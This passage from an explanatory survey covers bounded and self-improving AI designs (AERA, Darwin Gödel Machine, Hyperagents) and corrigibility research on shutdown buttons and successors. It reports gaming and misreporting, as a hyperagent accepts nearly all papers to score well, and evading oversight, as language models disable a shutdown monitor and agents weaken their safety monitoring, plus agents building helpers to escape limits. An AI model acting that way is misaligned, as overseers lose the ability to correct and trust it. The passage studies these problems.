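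Such a restriction should make several safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, the question of whether an agent would keep its design if it could change it, which tiling theorems also address. Another is ontology identification, which means finding which parts of an AI system's model of the world correspond to the things its goals are about. The restriction should also make it easier to keep the system from acquiring dangerous abilities.

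In return, designers give up whatever abilities the agent could have gained by improving itself. Nobody knows how large that loss is, so it is unclear whether such an agent could be the first to reach a decisive level of ability. This is one reason MIRI did not restrict its research to these designs. A commenter on the entry says the approach matters only if a well-resourced organisation can do without self-improvement and still keep up with a medium-sized one that uses it.

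The ban also has to cover more than edits to code. People can't rewrite their brains, but they built calculators to do arithmetic differently. Arbital warns that an AI system might do something similar if it reasons very differently from how it would prefer to, and its supervisors might not always notice.

Another participant doubts that self-modification differs from ordinary AI research done with AI tools. The participant argues that if people can control this year's systems, letting those systems help design next year's shouldn't make control much harder. The reply cites Eurisko, which improved itself to some extent but left every problem of control to Lenat. The sceptic concedes that a program can test whether a new design performs better, but that testing whether people can control it may require a person. This seems to be the best argument for the restriction, because people have more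 time to check an algorithm that stays the same.

### A fixed top level over a learner

Deep learning doesn't fit this category neatly. People write the training algorithm but not the procedure that the trained network ends up using. An Arbital reader asks about an agent that starts with a set of features for describing its data and keeps replacing them with better ones. It might become very capable without editing its code.

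The commenter who suggested a fixed meta level in a discussion of tiling research had such systems in mind. In the workshop, a neural network could learn to order the jobs while a fixed program decided what the network trained on and for how long. The meta level never has to approve a replacement for itself, so it avoids the Löbian obstacle. Designers could also try to prove what the learner will eventually become.

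A critic in the same discussion argued that proofs about the long run help little, because interesting learners take too long to get there. The critic added that if nobody knows what procedure the learner has found, nobody can rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own preferences about self-improvement. The commenter answered that a good guarantee would show that such parts are too contained to act on those preferences, but did not explain how designers could prove this. A fixed top level is therefore worth more when people can also read what the system has learned.

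### Small rules and a fixed executive

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a system of this more readable kind. They designed AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, to control machinery such as robots and power grids without further help from its designers. It has a fixed "executive" that schedules and runs programs, and a memory whose contents change constantly.

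AERA's autonomy is limited in three ways. Its mission includes constraints as well as goals. It has limited time, memory, processing power and knowledge. It must also never rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the part that manages its motivations, because doing so might let it break the designers' constraints.

AERA starts from a small "seed" of code containing top-level goals, called drives, and a few models that connect them to things the system can observe. The system can't directly observe whether it is meeting a drive such as "keep operating successfully", so a model might link that drive to a reward from the owner. Each model is a small rule about cause and effect, and the system can use it in both directions. For example, it can use the rule "if a hand holding a cube moves, the cube moves" to predict where the cube will go, or to work out that it should grab the cube in order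 to move it. AERA learns most of its models itself, and a working system may have thousands.

AERA learns when a prediction fails or a goal comes about unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for an earlier event that might be the cause, and makes a new model from the pair. Suppose AERA has a model that any bus goes to the university. Two number 19 buses with different licence plates do go there, but a 14 and a 15 don't. AERA creates several competing conditions on the original model, and further evidence can rule out all but the one that requires a 19 and ignores the plate.

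AERA's self-model comes from the same process. Whenever a model makes a prediction, the executive records this in memory in the same form as sensor data. AERA can therefore learn models about its other models, such as a model of when one of them fails.

There is usually more to think about than time allows, so AERA divides all its reasoning into small jobs, each of which applies one program to one input. The priority of a job that makes a prediction is

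urgency × likelihood × utility

- **Urgency** rises as the input's deadline approaches. It equals 1 − *h*/(*h*_max + *U*), where *h* is the time left, *h*_max is the longest time left for any input, and *U* is a positive constant. If *h*_max is 9 seconds and *U* is 1 second, an input with 1 second left has an urgency of 0.9, and one with 9 seconds left has 0.1.
- **Likelihood** is 1 for a sensor reading. For a prediction, it is the product of the reliabilities of the models behind it. A model's reliability is its number of correct predictions divided by one more than its total number of predictions. A model that was right 9 times out of 9 has a reliability of 0.9, and a prediction that depends on two such models has a likelihood of 0.81.
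- **Utility** is high if the model has produced valuable goals that the system has not yet achieved.

The system runs the jobs with the highest priority first and cancels those that are no longer relevant. This is metareasoning by a fixed formula, and it avoids the regress because calculating a priority takes only a few operations. However, Nivel and colleagues don't prove that the resulting order is close to the best one.

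AERA adds every new model to memory without screening it first, but gives it a low reliability, so it has little influence at first. A model that was right on its only attempt has a reliability of 0.5. If a model's reliability falls below a threshold, the system stops using its predictions but continues to score them, so its reliability can recover. The system deletes a model if its reliability falls below a second, lower threshold.

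Nivel and colleagues argue that AERA, unlike a Gödel machine, needs no protection against destructive rewrites because each change is tiny and experience removes the bad ones. But a model loses reliability only after it fails, which is too late if the first failure does permanent damage. They admit that a deceptive or hostile environment could make AERA's changes useless.

### Learning to conduct an interview

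To test AERA, Nivel and colleagues had it watch one person interview another. The two people sat at separate screens and saw each other as avatars at a virtual desk, while AERA received their movements, words and intonation. AERA's seed contained basic commands such as grab and point, categories for what it could sense, and goals such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you".

In the first experiment, the interviewer told the other person where to put coloured cubes and spheres. AERA watched for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns of conversation, and then took over each role without errors. It had learned to connect the word "there" with a pointing gesture, and that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to do it.

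In the second experiment, the two people discussed how to recycle six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper. They used a vocabulary of 100 words, and AERA received no grammar. This time it watched for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, and again made no errors afterwards. In one test, a person deliberately gave long answers to AERA's first questions. AERA had never encountered this before, but it predicted that the interview would run over time, so it interrupted.

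AERA's perfect scores come from a narrow test. In the first experiment, it watched two of its own developers, and in the second it then talked with one of the people it had watched. The researchers looked for errors in recordings lasting tens of minutes. AERA clearly learned the routine of one pair of speakers, but the results don't show how it would perform with a stranger.

The experiments also left out part of AERA's reflective design. When overloaded, the system can raise its thresholds for keeping models or lower the priority of some drives. Nivel and colleagues had built these functions, but in the demonstration AERA didn't use its self-model to control its reasoning in this way.

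According to the AERA project's website, the system is still under development in Iceland. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) describes a related design that also balances the quality of a plan against its deadline. The design adds reasoning about whether a safety property, such as keeping a robot out of a forbidden area of a factory, still holds when the system combines parts. The paper gives no test results.

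### Coding agents that edit their own code

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) divides research since the mid-2000s into studies of the theoretical limits on self-improvement and efforts to build practical mechanisms that automate design. Today's self-modifying coding agents belong to the second group.

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues starts with a simple agent that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The agent can rewrite its prompts, tools and workflow, but the weights of the language model it calls never change. In each round, the system picks an agent, uses that agent's benchmark logs to propose a new feature, and has the agent add the feature to its own code. The new features included better editing tools and ways to manage long inputs.

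The system keeps working versions in an archive even when they score worse than their parents, because a poor version may contain an idea that becomes useful several changes later. The agents can't rewrite this archive or the rule for choosing which version to modify next. Zhang and colleagues would like agents to eventually retrain their own language models too, but left this out because it takes so much computation.

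The system improved on SWE-bench and also on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, where its best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two restricted versions of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications. In the other, each new agent replaced the last, so the system could not return to an earlier version.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses among versions using a measure based on their descendants' scores. Wang and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The real system only estimates the measure, so the Gödel machine's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

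Wang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements depended on one language model. They developed an agent with GPT-5 mini, then ran it with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Lite, another set of programming tasks. It matched the best officially checked agents designed by people. The system never changes a model's weights, and its improvements to the code around one model can therefore carry over to another.

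### Rewriting the part that proposes changes

A coding agent that gets better at its benchmark may also get better at editing itself, because both tasks involve programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would have no such advantage. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on a human-written step to decide what each agent should improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that step as well.

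A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can change the program's prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of calls to the language model. It can't change the model's weights, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. The code runs in a sandbox with no general internet access and with limits on time, memory and computing power.

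As in the earlier system, a new version only has to run to enter the archive. The rule for choosing parents multiplies two quantities:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − α_mid))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Here α is the agent's score, α_mid is the average score of the three best agents, and *n* is the number of working children the agent has. An agent that scores α_mid and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that scores 10 percentage points lower but has no children gets about 0.27, so the system is more likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

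The researchers ran each method five times and reported the median result. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. The system also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design reward functions for training a simulated robot.

| System | Accuracy on paper decisions | Score on robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0% | 0.060 |
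| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0% | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to these tasks | 59% | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |

The starting score of 0% on paper decisions is misleading because the initial agent didn't put its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do that. The difference between Hyperagents and the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but letting the meta agent change itself made a significant difference on both tasks.

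The best evidence that the system learned how to improve comes from a third task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had developed on the first two tasks, froze them, and gave each 50 rounds to improve a new task agent. Accuracy rose by 62 percentage points with a transferred meta agent, while the median gain with the original meta agent was zero. The transferred meta agents had added records of past performance and a memory for notes about which changes had worked.

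Here too the initial agent failed because of its answer format, so some of the transferred skill may be in fixing such problems. With 200 rounds and a meta agent that could still change, hyperagents reached 61% from scratch and 64% after transfer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred skills seem to have sped up early progress more than they raised the final result.

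In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues also let the system edit the rule for choosing parents. The system started with random choice and repeatedly invented rules related to the bandit algorithm UCB1. Its average test score over the paper and robot tasks was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment gives no evidence that keeping the rule fixed had held the system back.

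### Tests instead of proofs

| Design | Part it can rewrite | Fixed part | Gate | Budget | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-algorithm agent | None of its algorithms | All its algorithms | None, as it proposes no changes to itself | Available hardware | None, but people can understand its algorithms |
| Fixed top level | Whatever the learner learns | The learning algorithm | The learning algorithm's own update rule | Training time | Possibly a theorem about the top level |
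| AERA | Its models | The executive and the management of motivations | None on entry, but it deletes unreliable models | Time and memory, with deadlines for inputs | None |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Model weights, benchmarks, archive, choice of parents, and the step that proposes improvements | The new version compiles and can edit code | 80 rounds | None |
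| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model weights and benchmarks | Estimated scores of descendants guide the search | Allocated processor hours | None with estimated scores |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Model weights, tasks, evaluator, sandbox and, usually, choice of parents | The new version runs | 80 to 200 rounds in the main experiments, with a time limit for each | None |

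AERA and the three coding systems use experience or tests where a Gödel machine would require a proof. Bas Steunebrink, who worked on AERA, gives one reason for this choice in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. He worries that proofs put too much responsibility on designers, who can't foresee every environment a self-improving system will encounter.

Tests have a related weakness, because designers can't foresee every task either. A system that picks the best of many versions will also tend to pick one that scored well partly by luck on the tasks used for the comparison. The Polyglot results are consistent with this. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. The corresponding gains for Hyperagents were 20 and 18.3 points.

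Information about the tests can also reach the part that proposes changes. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to improve receives SWE-bench's private tests for a task the agent has attempted, although the agent can't see them while it works on the task. The step is prompted to suggest general improvements rather than fixes for a particular task, but a prompt can't enforce this. Zhang and colleagues kept the final test tasks away from both parts of a hyperagent, but they warn that a system could still game the tasks it trains on.

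One hyperagent came to accept 99% of the papers it reviewed, and its accuracy was only 49%. A check for lopsided predictions that the system had written itself detected the problem, and accuracy rose to 63% after a correction. The fixed evaluation rewarded that correction because it also counted papers that the conferences had rejected. If it had measured only the share of accepted papers that the agent recognised, accepting nearly everything would have earned an almost perfect score.

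## Whether the agent would leave its limits in place

An agent that is banned from modifying its own code can get much the same result by building something outside itself. Suppose the scheduler can't change its search routine but can start programs on the workshop's other computers. It could write a better search program, run it on a second machine and use the answer, all without changing its own code.

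In Yudkowsky's example, people did the same when they built calculators instead of rewriting their brains. Wanting correct sums was enough to motivate them, even without a drive to improve themselves. They could make calculators from other things, so they didn't need to find one already made.

Arbital describes a gap between how an agent thinks and how it would prefer to think. The wider this gap, the more the agent gains from a helper. A scheduler with a nearly ideal routine would gain little, while one that has to use a routine it knows is poor could benefit every morning. Tightening a limit can therefore give the agent more reason to get around it.

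Designers could also restrict what the agent builds. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes how strict this rule might have to be. All the agent's reasoning would run on fixed, known algorithms, and the agent could build nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. The scheduler could still work under that rule, but a coding agent couldn't, because its job is to write programs.

### Whether self-modification is a separate problem

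In the discussion under Arbital's entry on agents that don't improve themselves, Paul Christiano sees no real difference between self-modification and AI research done with AI tools. He expects those tools to improve, probably smoothly, until human help no longer adds anything. He argues that if a system builds uncontrolled helpers on its own initiative, people had already lost control of that system.

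Christiano does see a danger that AI systems might become very good at designing AI but much worse at helping people control it. People would then need either a method of control that worked on every later system or an agreement to develop AI more slowly. But this danger would exist even if the design tools were not themselves AI systems that people had to control. He thinks a ban on self-modification matters separately only if progress is extremely fast. In that case, even if a project stopped all its outside competitors, its own AI might create another AI that became too powerful before anyone could respond.

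Yudkowsky replies that this is the kind of scenario he worries about. He compares AI to a rocket that is harder to steer than to fuel, and expects AI systems that design new algorithms to give no help with control. He adds that although training changes a neural network, people still understand the training algorithm and may be able to monitor what the system is thinking. Algorithms that an AI system invented might make that monitoring impossible.

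Christiano concedes that many rounds of AI design make control harder, because control has to keep up in every round and one failure can affect all later systems. He considers this a difference of degree and sees no reason to rule out help entirely.

Christiano assumes that progress is gradual enough for people to adapt their methods of control, with help from the systems they already have. Yudkowsky assumes that designs can change faster than people's understanding of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but that AI can't yet fully build its own successors. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI tools will gradually take over AI research. But the amount of code doesn't measure whether methods of control are keeping up, which is what Christiano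 and Yudkowsky disagree about.

Christiano's objection doesn't weaken the calculator argument, because if building a helper and rewriting oneself are the same kind of act, a ban that covers only rewriting achieves even less.

### Properties that an agent keeps

An agent might still respect a limit if it wanted to keep it. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes properties that an agent would keep however its designers first set them. Goals are the standard example. Omohundro's argument implies that agents with very different goals would each want to keep their own. An agent may also keep its decision theory or its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence.

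An agent that improves itself has a reason to fix most of its faults, such as playing poker badly or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. It has no such reason to fix a wrong goal, so designers have to get the goal right themselves.

A step budget is more like the poker problem. Whatever its goal, the scheduler can usually do better with two million steps than with one million, and better still with four million. Agents with different budgets would therefore all want larger ones rather than each wanting to keep its own. This means a budget that is only a line of code is not a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, and a self-improving agent would tend to remove it.

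An agent can have a reason to keep a limit if the limit is part of its goal. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* considers an agent that aims to complete a task while using little computation. Looking for a better plan also uses computation, so the agent has a reason to stop looking. The agent would also keep the value it places on saving computation, whether high or low.

The goal also has to count the steps that other machines run for the scheduler. Suppose the goal subtracts 0.1 from a schedule's value for every million steps. The scheduler's own search takes a million steps and finds a schedule worth 9, for a total of 8.9. A helper on another machine would use nine million more steps and find a schedule worth 9.6. Using the helper raises the total to 9.5 if the goal counts only the scheduler's own steps, but lowers it to 8.6 if the goal counts every step.

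An agent that searches less is less likely to find a way round an imperfect measure. This may protect against obscure loopholes, but running a program on another computer is not an obscure one.

An agent willing to keep a limit may also be willing to drop it. A satisficer, for example, might accept either another satisficer or a maximiser as its successor. Arbital calls satisficing "reflectively consistent" because the agent approves of its own way of thinking, but not "reflectively stable" because it also approves of other ways.

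In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, Christiano suggests building a system that defers to human judgment, rather than finding the right setting for each of these properties. Such a system would keep its budget because people wanted it to. He finds this more promising because designers already need a way to make AI systems defer to people about values.

### Corrigibility and successors

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. It must let its programmers change it or turn it off, must not deceive them, and should repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Any new agents it creates must also be corrigible. Christiano, in a post also called *Corrigibility*, uses the word more broadly to include helping people notice their mistakes, stay informed and make sure their AI systems keep these properties.

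Research has focused on the simpler problem of a shutdown button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a reflectively consistent off-switch, meaning one that an AI system would want to keep even if it could rewrite itself.

Soares and colleagues examined an agent with two utility functions. It uses U_N for its normal work and switches to U_S, which rewards shutting down, if someone presses the button. If the agent expects more utility from one case than the other, it has a reason to cause or prevent the press. They therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the agent's earlier action *a*:

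*f*(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed; *a*] − E[U_S | pressed; *a*]

The agent now expects the same utility either way, and it shuts down when someone presses the button. But the correction also removes its reason to build successors that shut down. In the paper's example, the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose including a stop command takes a little effort and lowers the value of the work from 100 to 99.99. Without the command, the machines would keep running after someone pressed the button, an outcome worth −1,000 under U_S.

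| Software | U_N if not pressed | U_S if pressed | Correction | Total if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 99.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop command because the correction fully compensates it for the damage. Soares and colleagues proved that this happens no matter how small the saving or how great the damage. Telling the agent to preserve its ability to shut down above all else doesn't work either, because it might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it still can.

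The later paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) aims for agents that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, but it doesn't address repairing or preserving safety measures.

In one example from *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), an agent running a car factory can build a second assembly line, controlled by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or ignores it. One version of the agent builds the stoppable line and stops it after someone presses the main agent's button. Both lines cost the same, so the example doesn't test whether the agent would still choose the stoppable line if it cost more.

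*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five goals: defer to people, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and do the task. The goals are weighted so that safety outweighs the task. The agent is supposed to wait for approval before each action, including creating a sub-agent. Nayebi proves an upper bound on the chance that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible over a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that every sub-agent inherits the same five goals, so it doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass them on.

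The bound also applies only to extremely short-sighted agents. The proof requires each of three safety margins to be larger than 2*S*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and *S* is an upper limit on the reward in one round. The smallest margin is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, while *S* is more than four times that weight. The margins can therefore be large enough only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent must value a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. If γ is 0.1, the bound over ten rounds multiplies the agent's errors by about 1.1 billion. The true chance of failure may be much lower than the bound, but the bound is useful only if the errors are almost zero.

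Nayebi proves that no program can always determine whether a sub-agent will ever violate corrigibility after someone changes its goals. As with Moser and colleagues' gate, a program can still check a limited number of steps.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead changes how the agent values its actions. The agent can refuse any change to its goal without penalty, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent one. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts if it refuses all changes, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, which is worth 10, or first make a detour to disable its shutdown signal, which lowers the value to 9. If the bonus is 0.1, the robot does best by going straight to the target and accepting shutdown, for a reward of 10.1. It receives this reward when it chooses the action, so a later shutdown doesn't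 reduce the reward.

To extend this to successors, Hudson also lets the agent refuse changes to its successors' goals, and adds a penalty for creating any successor that isn't corrigible or wouldn't pass corrigibility on. The penalty is larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. Hudson proves that the resulting goal makes the agent corrigible, along with every later agent it has an incentive to create.

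However, the theorem assumes a known list of the actions that create such successors. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. The scheduler's helper wouldn't be on that list if it were an ordinary search program. Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties of this kind, because an agent that still benefits from the forbidden result will look for ways to get it that aren't penalized.

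Hudson also tested the basic method on three language models. The models had to pass coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. Instructing them to follow the transformed goal reduced this to 1%, but they still tried to cheat about as often. None of the experiments involved building a successor.

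### Whether bounded AI is viable

An agent's limits can hold even if it would try to get round them, as long as it is too weak to succeed. Supporters of bounded AI propose systems that people can interrupt and that are very capable in one field but lack the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Their example is AlphaFold, which has been very useful to biologists but can do little besides predict the shapes of proteins. Similarly, a system that designs drugs doesn't need to understand politics or be persuasive.

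One objection is that useful and dangerous abilities are often the same. A system that can write any program its users need can also write itself a helper. A model may also gain abilities when developers connect it to tools, so limiting the model alone isn't enough. Supporters point out that language models have been good at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others, but much of their evidence is from early 2025, and general-purpose models have improved greatly since then. Developers who accept limits may also lose to competitors who don't. Bounded AI therefore seems viable for narrow tools like the scheduler, but much less so for the coding agents that AI companies use in their own research.

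Governments can also impose limits from outside. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. This would limit recursion to between four and six such steps a year, and a model couldn't remove the limit by editing its own code. But a series of smaller improvements might never count as "much stronger", and the wait would work only if companies complied.

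thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. The post agrees, but doubts that the risk reports and tests in Amodei's plan would have much force, because a company could game them. Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, which would require leading companies to show credibly that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

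Enforcing an outside limit also requires monitoring that the agents can't disable. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring.
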